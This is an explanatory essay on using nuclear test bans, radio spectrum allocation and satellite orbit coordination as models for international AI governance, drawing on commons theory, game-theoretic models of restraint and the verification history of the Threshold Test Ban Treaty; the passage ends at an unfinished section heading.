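# Nuclear test bans, radio spectrum and satellite orbits as models for governing AI

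## The three regimes and what there is to govern in AI

Through treaties, states have agreed to limit or ban nuclear test explosions, to assign radio frequencies so that one country's signals do not drown out another's, and to coordinate the orbits their satellites occupy. Each of these arrangements is a regime, meaning the rules, bodies and procedures by which states govern one domain together. As AI systems have grown more capable, officials, company heads and researchers have looked to older regimes for ways to control them jointly. They cite nuclear institutions most often. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, and that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

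### Nuclear test bans

A test ban is a treaty that forbids some or all of the explosions that states use to find out whether a nuclear weapon design works. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union concluded the first in Moscow in August 1963, after protests over the effects of testing on health and the environment. It entered into force on October 10, 1963, according to the US National Archives. Article I of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), in the Centre for International Law's text, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal provided they did not cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state conducting them, and the nuclear powers continued to test underground.

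In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each underground weapon test to 150 kilotons (FAS, *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974). *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, puts that limit at about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The parties left explosions for peaceful purposes to a separate agreement. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990.

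The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, or CTBT, drops the underground exemption and the ceiling on yield of earlier treaties. It forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the Centre for International Law's text of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). Negotiators in Geneva needed consensus and failed to reach it, chiefly because of India. Australia then took the draft to the UN General Assembly, where it passed with three votes against, according to *30 years later* (2026) from the physicians' organization IPPNW. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first, according to the CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*. The treaty bans only explosions, so weapons laboratories may still run computer simulations and "subcritical" tests, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. It also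 does not prevent a nuclear power from keeping its weapons or building more.

### Radio frequencies and satellite positions

The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that people use to send signals. A receiver picks out a transmission by filtering out everything outside a narrow band of frequencies and decoding what remains. If two transmitters within range use the same frequency at the same time, their waves add together at the antenna and the filter lets both through. The receiver usually loses the weaker signal, and it may lose both if they are about equally strong. Once a transmitter stops, others can use its frequency, so spectrum is scarce only because transmitters in the same area can't share a frequency at the same time without interfering.

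A government can license the transmitters on its own soil, but radio waves cross borders, and ships and aircraft carry their equipment from country to country (Morozova, Bergamasco et al., *Spectrum Management / ITU-R*). States therefore coordinate through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency whose Radio Regulations go back to 1906. The ITU's constitution requires every station to operate without causing "harmful interference" to services that follow the rules. The term covers only interference that endangers navigation or other safety services, or that "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" a service operating under the Radio Regulations. Members keep their "entire freedom" over military radio installations, which must take measures against harmful interference only so far as possible.

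The geostationary orbit is a ring about 35,800 kilometers above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it stays over one point and a dish on the ground can stay aimed at it. One such satellite can serve a third of the Earth's surface. States identify a position on the ring, called an orbital slot, by its longitude. The ring is some 265,000 kilometers around, and the main limit on how many satellites it can hold is radio interference. Two satellites using the same frequencies must be far enough apart for a ground antenna's beam to separate them. At a spacing of two degrees, for instance, the whole ring holds 180 satellites per frequency band, and a broadcaster in Africa cannot use the slots above the mid-Pacific. The shortage of slots is thus largely a shortage of spectrum, which helps to explain why one agency coordinates both. Satellites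 in lower orbits move across the sky and have no fixed slot, but they need frequencies too. The ITU constitution describes frequencies and "any associated orbits" together as "limited natural resources".

### What "global commons" means in law

Lawyers and diplomats often call such domains global commons. *Managing the Global Commons* (Schrijver, 2016) defines these as areas and natural resources that states share and that fall under no single state's jurisdiction. The usual examples, listed by the biodiversity panel IPBES, are the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space. The idea goes back to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who in 1609 disputed Portugal's claim to control the sea route to the East Indies. He argued that nobody can own what nobody can occupy, and that a thing should stay common if one person's use of it leaves enough for everyone else. The second argument no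 longer holds for fishing, because modern fleets can catch too much to leave enough for others, and it never suited geostationary slots, which are limited in number.

The term "global commons" has no authoritative definition, as Goehring (2021) shows in *Why Isn't Outer Space a Global Commons?*, and people use it for two different ideas. Military and diplomatic writers mean a domain that everyone is free to use. In economic contexts, the term tends to imply shared ownership, public management or limits on use, all of which constrain users. The law of the sea contains both ideas. Ships of every nation may use the high seas, while the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and puts an international authority in charge of its minerals.

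Governments disagree about whether outer space is a commons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 opens space to all states and bars any of them from appropriating it, which makes it a commons in the enabling sense. Yet a US executive order on mining the Moon and asteroids says of outer space that the United States "does not view it as a global commons" (Federal Register, 2020). Goehring reads this as a rejection of the constraining sense only. Goehring also repeats the space-law scholar Eytan Tepper's caution to distinguish a resource from the legal regime that governs it. A common-pool resource, in economics, is one that is hard to keep others out of and that each user's use reduces for the rest. Whether AI has those two properties is a separate question from who has jurisdiction over it.

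Orbits fit the legal label well because no state owns any part of the geostationary ring and every state may use it. Spectrum fits nearly as well. Governments license it at home, but no government can clear a frequency of foreign signals on its own authority.

Test bans fit the commons model only in part. The 1963 treaty protected a commons, the air. Strictly, the air above a country is part of that country's airspace, but Schrijver calls the distinction formalistic because air moves freely and works as a true global commons. Fallout moved with the air, and the treaty's preamble lists an end to "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances" among its aims. For the same reason, the debris clause prohibits an underground test only if its debris crosses the tester's borders. But the weapons, the test sites and whatever the scientists learned there remained national property.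 The later treaties have even less to do with a commons. They restrict what a state may do underground on its own territory, and the 1996 treaty mentions the environment only in a preamble line noting "views expressed" about a possible benefit.

Governing AI is more like the later test bans than like managing spectrum or orbits. Data centers are on national territory, companies own most of the equipment in them, and it is clear which government has jurisdiction. An agreement on AI would mostly restrict what states and firms do at home with their own property, rather than divide up resources that no one owns.

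### What an AI agreement could act on

Developers make a large AI model by running one enormous computation on thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processors and similar accelerators, in data centers with heavy power supplies and cooling. Because chips and data centers are physical, a government can count, license or refuse them when they are manufactured, sold, shipped or housed. Klyman and Piliero are otherwise skeptical of the nuclear comparison, but they see one fortunate similarity here. Few actors have had enough of the necessary input, whether enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb or advanced chips for an advanced model.

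The computation is a training run, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model performs well on its training data. Analysts compare runs by compute, the amount of computing power they use, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) includes proposals for developers to notify their home government of the most capable models they train. Companies that rent out computing power would also identify and report their largest customers, much as banks must track customers who make large transactions.

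A training run is the part of AI most like a nuclear test explosion, because it is an event with a beginning and an end, and a treaty can forbid it or cap its size. But states use tests to learn about weapons they have already built, and a country can own bombs without ever testing one. A training run produces the model itself, so a ban on large runs would restrict AI more than a test ban restricts nuclear arsenals.

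The training run produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer has published the weights, very little can stop their spread, and users can cheaply remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own data. An agreement could require developers to guard weights against theft or not to publish them, but it could not recall copies already in circulation, a difficulty that does not arise with test explosions, radio frequencies or orbital slots.

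An agreement could also leave development alone and govern release and use, setting rules on whom companies may offer a model to, after what checks, and what people may use it for. Klyman and Piliero prefer this approach. They point out that the United States and China cannot stop each other from acquiring the means for cyberattacks, yet in 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to use such attacks to steal intellectual property. The two countries could make a similar pledge about AI in influence operations. Rules on use address the harm directly, but they apply only once the model exists, and they require monitoring a great many users instead of a few developers.

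### Forty-three studies of the nuclear analogy

Most scholarly work on such borrowing concerns the nuclear domain. The political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed it systematically in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, combining terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up the reference lists. To qualify, a study had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which Hatz defined broadly enough to include Cold War strategy. Hatz excluded work that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, work that made no explicit recommendations, and arguments for extending existing law to particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons.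 Forty-three studies remained. These criteria tilt the sample somewhat, because they exclude studies that find nuclear history useless for AI and recommend nothing further. The count therefore doesn't show how many experts accept the comparison.

Hatz sorts the studies into four problem areas. The first is the early development of nuclear technology and the first attempts to control it, above all the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, on one reading because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. The second area is international security, where studies borrow strategic ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, rework mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one state from a bid for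 dominance. The third area, international institutions and agreements, covers a large group of studies, which often take the IAEA as a model and often criticize it. Hatz's examples of arms control treaties for this group cover missiles, strategic arms, and chemical and biological weapons, but not the test bans. The fourth area, which is relatively new, is domestic safety regulation. Studies here look at how nuclear regulators make operators demonstrate that a risk stays below a set threshold, or at who pays after an accident.

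Critics commonly raise three objections to the nuclear analogy. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device. Klyman and Piliero note that a civilian reactor can run without bomb-grade enrichment or plutonium reprocessing, so inspectors can look for those activities, but an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Second, private companies develop most AI. By Klyman and Piliero's figures, firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that governments tightly control nuclear weapons but have no such control over the leading AI firms. Third, AI is hard to detect. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are bulky and conspicuous when they move, whereas software is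 neither, and even chips give off no radiation. Mauricio Baker, one of the reviewed authors, thinks this problem is manageable if the parties focus on chips and prepare the technical methods in advance.

These objections weigh most against copying the controls on nuclear weapons and materials. Two of them, general-purpose use and private ownership, are weaker against the radio model. Spectrum is also general-purpose, since telephones, weather forecasting, air traffic radar and armed forces all depend on it, and private companies do much of the transmitting. The ITU has some 900 sector members, including companies, in addition to its member states. These two features evidently do not rule out a working international regime, though they may still rule out a ban, which is a different kind of rule from an assignment of frequencies.

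Hatz replies that people can learn from an analogy's differences as well as its likenesses. The authors Hatz reviews take concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence and stability, and use them to state precisely where AI departs from the older case. They also use that history to warn against policies that worked for uranium but would fail for software, before anyone spends years negotiating them. And they use it to widen the range of proposals that people will discuss, given that serious statesmen once considered handing atomic energy to an international body. None of these uses requires the two domains to be much alike. Hatz grants, however, that transferring a policy directly does require close similarity, so the objections still apply to a negotiator who wants a clause to copy.

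### Comparing parts instead of wholes

Microsoft held a workshop in October 2023 with experts on bodies that govern aviation, nuclear energy, finance, climate science and particle physics, and then asked each expert for a chapter. In the resulting collection, the company concluded that which institution AI resembles most matters less than the governance functions AI needs. It named four: monitoring and managing global risks, setting common standards, building scientific consensus, and widening access to resources. These should serve three outcomes: control of the gravest risks, national rules that work together, and broadly shared progress.

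This method shows how one function can take quite different forms. To monitor risk, the IAEA has states declare their nuclear materials, then checks the declarations through inspections, sampling, cameras and satellite images. The Financial Stability Board monitors threats to the world's financial system, publishes early warnings and coordinates responses. A government could want only one of these for AI. Microsoft is not neutral, since it develops AI and rents out the computing power that its proposals would regulate, but the method does not depend on who suggested it. However, the collection has no case study of the ITU or the test bans, and a function such as "monitoring" is still too broad to show why a particular arrangement worked.

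A finer comparison requires naming a design feature, finding the condition that made it work, and checking whether AI meets that condition. Under the debris clause of 1963, for example, a state breaks the rule only when radioactive material from its underground test turns up outside its territory. This could work because an explosion may leave a physical trace that drifts to places where other states can collect it without asking permission. The clause does not transfer to AI, because a training run sends no such material across a border and its product is a file that stays wherever the developer keeps it. To meet the same condition, negotiators would have to find some other sign of a large training run that outsiders could observe.

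Two conditions recur across the three regimes, countable actors and a non-fungible resource. The actors are few and visible enough for a regime to list them all. The resource's units are individually identifiable and cannot stand in for one another. The orbital slot at 30 degrees east, for example, is not interchangeable with the slot at 100 degrees west, whereas chips of a given model all do the same work.

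The second step is the most open to error because, as several writers in Hatz's review concede, nobody can rerun history with one condition removed. Comparing cases within a regime helps a little. In 1963 three governments agreed, in a single negotiation, to stop nuclear tests in the air but not underground. Their rivalry and their wish for better weapons were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference by itself.

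## Why states keep some agreements and break others

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air but let governments keep testing underground, so they gave up less than the word "ban" suggests. Each government could also easily tell whether another had resumed testing in the air and could then do the same. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) counts this as part of the treaty's appeal. Whether an agreement lasts depends largely on how much a party would gain by cheating and how likely the others are to notice. The kind of agreement that makes sense depends on what the parties share, because a scheme for dividing a scarce resource does little about a danger that threatens them all.

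### Is AI a commons or a public good?

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives international examples of the four combinations. An oil reserve is rivalrous and excludable, which makes it a private good. Academic journals are excludable but not rivalrous, which makes them club goods. Ocean fish are rivalrous, but it is hard to keep others from catching them, so they are a common-pool resource. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are neither rivalrous nor excludable, so they are public goods.

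| | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can a holder keep others out? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum, across borders | Yes, in the same area at the same time | Not without other states' cooperation | Common-pool resource |
| Geostationary slots | Yes, on the same frequencies | Not without other states' cooperation | Common-pool resource |
| The atmosphere as a place to release waste | Yes | No | Common-pool resource |
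| A clean atmosphere to live in | No | No | Public good |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Weights that a developer keeps secret | No | Yes | Club good |
| Weights that a developer has published | No | No | Public good |
| A low risk of AI catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

The atmosphere appears twice because its type depends on what people use it for. "Public good" is a technical term that implies no approval, so published weights belong in that row even if some users do harm with them.

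AI as a whole has no row in the table, which explains much of the disagreement about what to call it. Creutzig, Denton, Hine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* that the world should govern AI as a global commons by regulating data, energy and compute. Their proposal is about who should have a say, and it can't rest on the economic definition of a commons alone, because chips and electricity are ordinary private goods.

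Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues from the economics of shared resources, starting with Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of a shared pasture. Each herder gets the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so all of them overgraze. The political economist Elinor Ostrom answered that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. Many real communities limit who may use a fishery or an irrigation system, monitor one another and penalize offenders, and some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, adds that letting people talk reduces overharvesting, contrary to what game theory predicts. Garrido-Merchán extends this approach to data, compute, models, knowledge and energy, arguing that use depletes each in some respect. For example, copying a dataset takes nothing away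 from it, but the labor of documenting and hosting it is limited.

The argument suits groups that already pool their resources, such as the BigScience workshop, which built openly licensed language models on publicly granted supercomputers. It is less convincing for the leading companies' models, because a company can keep outsiders away from its weights, while a common-pool resource is by definition hard to keep people out of. The criterion of needing scarce labor for maintenance is also too broad, since it would make nearly any good a commons.

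Blomquist and colleagues describe AI safety, rather than AI itself, as a public good. A company that makes its models safer pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing. Companies and governments therefore tend to spend too little and rely on one another's efforts. The paper also describes where the label fits badly. The chips, money and specialists that safety research needs are rivalrous and excludable, unlike a public good. Some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives governments a reason not to share it. Describing safety as a common responsibility can also obscure the particular responsibility of the few developers who create most of the risk.

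Public goods also differ in how many parties must contribute. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* has separate chapters on goods that a single best effort can supply and goods that depend on whoever contributes least. AI safety includes both kinds. One laboratory can discover a better way to test models and publish it for everybody, but one careless developer may be enough to let a dangerous model escape control, however careful the rest are. A rich state could therefore pay for the research alone, but it would need other states' help to keep dangerous models contained.

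Agafonow and Pérez, writing in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, an "additive" commons tragedy and "not subtractive". They see AI developers as more like polluters, who ruin the air by what they put into it, than herders, who ruin a pasture by what they take out. Each developer that cuts corners adds to a risk that everyone bears. They would therefore restrict critical chips to authorized laboratories, as governments restrict uranium. Of the three descriptions, this one is the most useful to a negotiator because it points to a limit on what each party does. Sharing out frequencies is a remedy for scarcity, but scarcity is not what makes frontier AI, the most advanced at any given time, dangerous.

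Labels such as "common-pool resource" do not show whether a state gains by breaking the rules. Spectrum and the atmosphere's capacity to absorb waste are both common-pool resources, but a broadcaster has its own reason to avoid a crowded frequency, while a polluter has no such reason to stop polluting.

### Two broadcasters

In the 1980s political scientists mostly explained international regimes as remedies for cheating. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected that some problems of cooperation have quite different properties. Stephen Krasner developed this objection in a 1991 article on global communications. According to Krasner, states negotiating over the spectrum all wanted to avoid interference but disagreed about which of several workable arrangements to adopt. Their relative power largely determined who did better. Spectrum allocation caused little conflict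 before the 1970s, when the distribution of benefits was not much in dispute. Conflict increased once new technologies had changed what states wanted and what they could do.

In a simple game, two neighboring countries each have a broadcaster, and there are two frequencies, one of which carries farther. Plan A gives the better frequency to the first broadcaster, and plan B gives it to the second. If the broadcasters follow different plans, they use the same frequency and nobody can hear either of them. The first number in each cell is the first broadcaster's payoff.

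| | Second follows plan A | Second follows plan B |
|---|---|---|
| **First follows plan A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First follows plan B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In the coordination problem that game theorists call the *Battle of the Sexes*, each party wants to follow the common rule once the other does, but they disagree about which rule it should be. Suppose two broadcasters have settled on plan A. The second would prefer plan B, but if it switches alone its payoff drops from 1 to 0, so it will keep to plan A without inspection. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls such a regime self-enforcing because a defector's own act harms it immediately, however the others respond. Fearon also calls the 1963 test ban self-enforcing, but in a weaker sense, since a state that resumed testing in the air would lose only when its rivals followed.

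States keep the rule without outside enforcement only while both want their own signals heard. A government that wants to drown out a foreign station gains from interference, so the payoffs above no longer apply. Krasner found that no regime formed for international radio broadcasting, where states disagreed about basic principles and power was unequal. In some cases, two transmitters also both spread their power across a whole band, and neither gains by moving to half of it alone, although both would do better if they divided it.

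Even when cheating is not a problem, governments can take a long time to choose a plan. Fearon models the choice as a contest in which each side holds out for the deal it prefers, and neither gets the benefits until they agree. In one example, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and governments discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average wait is one year. By Fearon's formula, halving the discount rate doubles the average wait to two years, because more patient governments expect to live with the result longer and so hold out longer.

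Fearon concludes that states nearly always have to choose among several possible agreements and then enforce the one they chose, so Krasner was wrong to ask whether coordination or cheating is the more common problem. The test ban talks fit this account. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had bargained for six years over a comprehensive ban, and they were stuck on how many on-site inspections to allow and how to conduct them. Radio and nuclear testing differ mainly in what happens after states reach an agreement.

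### A test ban and the temptation to cheat

A test ban is a restraint problem, in which each party gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. In a simple model, two rivals each decide in each round whether to test.

| | Second restrains | Second tests |
|---|---|---|
| **First restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First tests** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two states deciding whether to test nuclear weapons can face what game theorists call the Prisoners' Dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 points if neither tests and 1 if both do, and a state always gets 1 point more by testing, whatever the other does. In a single round both will test, although both would prefer that neither did. Restraint can last only if the rounds continue and a state that cheats now loses something later.

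Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. d is high if the government is patient and expects the rivalry to continue. Let p be the probability that the other side detects cheating in a given round, which in practice depends on sensors, intelligence and access to sites. Assume, as Fearon does for simplicity, that a state that discovers cheating responds by testing forever.

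A government that always restrains gets 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A government that cheats once gets 4 now. With probability p it then gets 1 in every later round, and with probability 1 − p nobody notices and it goes back to 3. Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d[p + 3(1 − p)]/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 4(1 − d) + d(3 − 2p), which simplifies to

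d ≥ 1/(1 + 2p).

A government that plans to cheat in every round until someone catches it faces the same threshold. If detection is certain (p = 1), d needs to be only 1/3, so even a government that doesn't care much about the future will comply. At p = 0.5, d must be at least 1/2, and at p = 0.1, at least 5/6. Governments can therefore keep an agreement when detection is poor, but only if they are patient.

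### What a decisive lead does

Suppose a state that cheats alone gains a lead big enough to dominate its rival, so that its payoff rises from 4 to 20. The same steps then give d ≥ 17/(17 + 2p).

| Chance of catching a cheat each round | Lowest d if the lone cheat gets 4 | Lowest d if the lone cheat gets 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

A government that gets 20 from cheating alone must be more patient to keep the agreement, even if detection is certain, than one that gets 4 and faces a 10 percent chance of detection. In Fearon's own model, the other side always discovers cheating, but only after a delay. With these payoffs per year and a discount rate of 10 percent, governments can sustain restraint with a delay of up to eleven years if the lone cheat gets 4, but only about thirteen months if it gets 20.

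A decisive lead can also remove the punishment. The 2 in the formula is what a cheating state loses per round once its rival retaliates, as its payoff falls from 3 to 1. If the cheating state is so far ahead that it still gets 3 or more after the rival resumes testing, it loses nothing, and cheating is the better choice at any value of d below 1. To deter cheating, the rival therefore has to retaliate before the lead is secure.

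The rounds may end. Stein argues that governments treat international politics as a finite game because states can disappear, so the promise of future cooperation carries less weight. If a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance per round that someone will win the race for good, its d can't exceed 0.9. With a payoff of 20, that is enough to sustain cooperation only if detection is almost certain.

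How closely AI resembles this version of the game is in dispute. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe how a lead might grow, with each advance helping to produce the next until rivals can't catch up. They contrast this with nuclear arsenals. Once the superpowers could each retaliate after a first strike, an extra warhead added little, so they could agree to limit the number they deployed. According to the paper, it is unknown whether the gains from more powerful AI will level off in the same way. If they do, the temptation will shrink toward that in the first column of the table.

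### Where AI's separate issues belong

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply a similar distinction to AI policy. They expect professional bodies and non-binding standards to do much to fix coordination failures, but think governments or international bodies must supply rewards and penalties when firms and states benefit from cutting corners. They expect states mostly to compete, because civilian advances in AI pass quickly into military technology.

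Agreeing on shared evaluation standards, which specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities, is a coordination problem like the one broadcasters face in choosing frequencies. If the United States, the European Union and China each require a different test, developers pay for three tests and nobody can compare the results. Each government would still prefer its own test, which its companies already know how to run. A government with a large market may settle the matter, as the United States has influenced aviation safety abroad by refusing flights from airlines that don't meet its standards. Agreeing to hold back a model that fails is a restraint problem, because once a bad result can delay a profitable release, a developer gains by testing carelessly or by training the model to pass.

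Incident reporting also combines a shared interest with a temptation to cheat. Companies and governments all benefit from a common form and definition of an incident, and once these exist nobody gains by using different ones. But each company would like to read the others' reports while keeping its own failures quiet. A company that stays silent usually avoids only some embarrassment or liability, which is worth far less than a decisive lead, so even a moderate chance of discovery may deter it.

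Limits on frontier AI training resemble the test ban. All parties may be safer if everyone observes a ceiling, but a state that exceeds it alone may gain a military or commercial advantage. The parties must also bargain over where to set the ceiling, which is easier when they are unsure who would win a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state that doesn't know whether it would win has reason to limit the losses of whoever comes second. Its interest in limits may fade as it grows confident of winning.

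Training limits would no longer fit this game if governments became convinced that whoever trains the most powerful system will probably lose control of it. The payoff for racing alone would then fall below 3, and each state would prefer restraint as long as the others restrained themselves too. Each would still need to know that the others see the danger the same way, because a state that expects its rival to race may race as well. Stein calls arrangements that provide this reassurance "assurance regimes". How hard a training limit is to enforce therefore depends partly on how likely developers are to lose control of what they build, which is an unsettled scientific question.

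### Have major powers ever given up something they could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which major powers limited their work on a potent military technology without a ready substitute. In the game's terms, a substitute reduces the gain from cheating, because a state that keeps the rule can get most of the same benefit by other means.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 looks like a counterexample, since the major powers agreed not to develop or stockpile a whole class of weapons. The paper replies persuasively that those powers already had nuclear weapons, which did the same job better. It cites British analysts who thought biological weapons would add a "negligible" deterrent to the hydrogen bomb. The convention also had no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The paper is also persuasive on the Outer Space Treaty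 of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. That treaty restricts deployment but not development, and the superpowers had largely lost interest in such weapons by then.

Their answer on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is weaker. They argue that the defenses it limited would not have changed the strategic balance, and that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable. But Fearon counts the number and placement of these defenses among the main obstacles in the negotiations, which suggests that the two governments thought they had some value at the time.

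The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 fits the claim about substitutes, because the major powers had other weapons to rely on. But it conflicts with another claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that history offers no precedent for verified limits that bind the major powers. The convention subjects the United States, Russia and China to international inspection, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list it as a precedent for international verification in their own table of governance models. Major powers have evidently accepted inspectors, at least for weapons they could do without.

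The test bans support the claim, because each left the nuclear powers a substitute for the tests it banned. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, the 1974 treaty allowed smaller explosions, and the 1996 treaty let them keep their existing weapons and study them without exploding them.

The claim still has two weaknesses as a guide to the future. First, almost every weapon has some substitute, and it is easy to decide after the fact that whatever states gave up can't have mattered much. A fair test would use evidence of what governments believed when they signed, such as the British assessment of biological weapons. Second, the record depends partly on how well states could monitor one another. Fearon observes that governments don't bargain seriously when they expect no deal to be enforceable, and that arms talks in the 1950s were largely propaganda. Reconnaissance satellites later made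 it possible to verify limits on missiles. Some agreements may therefore be missing from the record because states had no way to verify them and never tried to negotiate them.

If this claim holds for AI, whether states keep to a training ceiling would depend on what they could still do below it. If smaller or specialized models provided most of the military value, states could rely on them as they relied on underground testing after the 1963 test ban. If the largest models could do things that no number of smaller ones could, a limit would require the major powers to give up a military capability they couldn't replace, which, on this reading of the record, they have never done.

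## Setting a limit that can be measured

A limit on AI training, like a limit on nuclear tests, needs a number and a way for other parties to tell when someone has exceeded it. The closest precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped the yield of a weapon test (the energy the explosion releases) at 150 kilotons. Seismologists abroad had to estimate that energy from ground shaking thousands of kilometers away, and for most of the 1980s the US government used these estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating.

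### Where the 150 kilotons came from

The 150-kiloton limit was a political choice. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 on arriving in Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily have monitored any of the three limits, and the highest interfered least with the American weapons program.

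Ifft, who was deputy to the chief US negotiator, still considers the 150-kiloton limit a real constraint in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above that yield between 1972 and 1976, the year the limit took effect. Both governments had almost two years' notice, and they used it to test large new warheads before the limit applied. Some of the American warheads had two to seven times the permitted yield. A compute ceiling with a start date would give AI developers the same reason to rush through large training runs beforehand.

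The negotiators also dealt with two problems that a compute ceiling would raise. Weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep using nuclear explosions to dig canals and put out oil-well fires, which nobody could reliably tell apart from weapon tests. The separate agreement on peaceful explosions, signed in 1976, therefore counted any explosion inside a declared test site as a weapon test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. The 150-kiloton cap applied to each explosion of either kind, and a group of peaceful explosions set off together could total no more than 1,500 kilotons. A compute ceiling would need a similar rule for adding up the parts of a training run that a developer splits between data centers or spreads over months.

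### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends compression waves through the Earth. At a distant station, seismologists measure A, the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, and T, the time one cycle of the wave takes. They calculate the magnitude as m = log(A/T) + C, where C corrects for distance, and average it over many stations. The logarithm is base 10, so one extra unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion for waves of the same period.

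The second step converts magnitude into yield with the relation

m = a + b log Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Solving for the yield gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b). The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the rise in magnitude when the yield goes up tenfold. Seismologists find both by plotting the magnitudes of past explosions whose yields they already know.

The constants differ from place to place because some rock passes more of the blast into seismic waves, and some absorbs more of the waves as they travel. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot, which weakens the waves considerably. The mantle under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, has no such effect, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives published constants for explosions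 in hard rock at Semipalatinsk and below the water table in Nevada.

| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a device of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal maximum, and stations around the world record a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who uses the Nevada constants calculates (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.67, and 10^2.67 is about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit. This calculation is only an illustration, since the US government kept its own constants secret, but a similar error occurred in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

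### The charges of cheating

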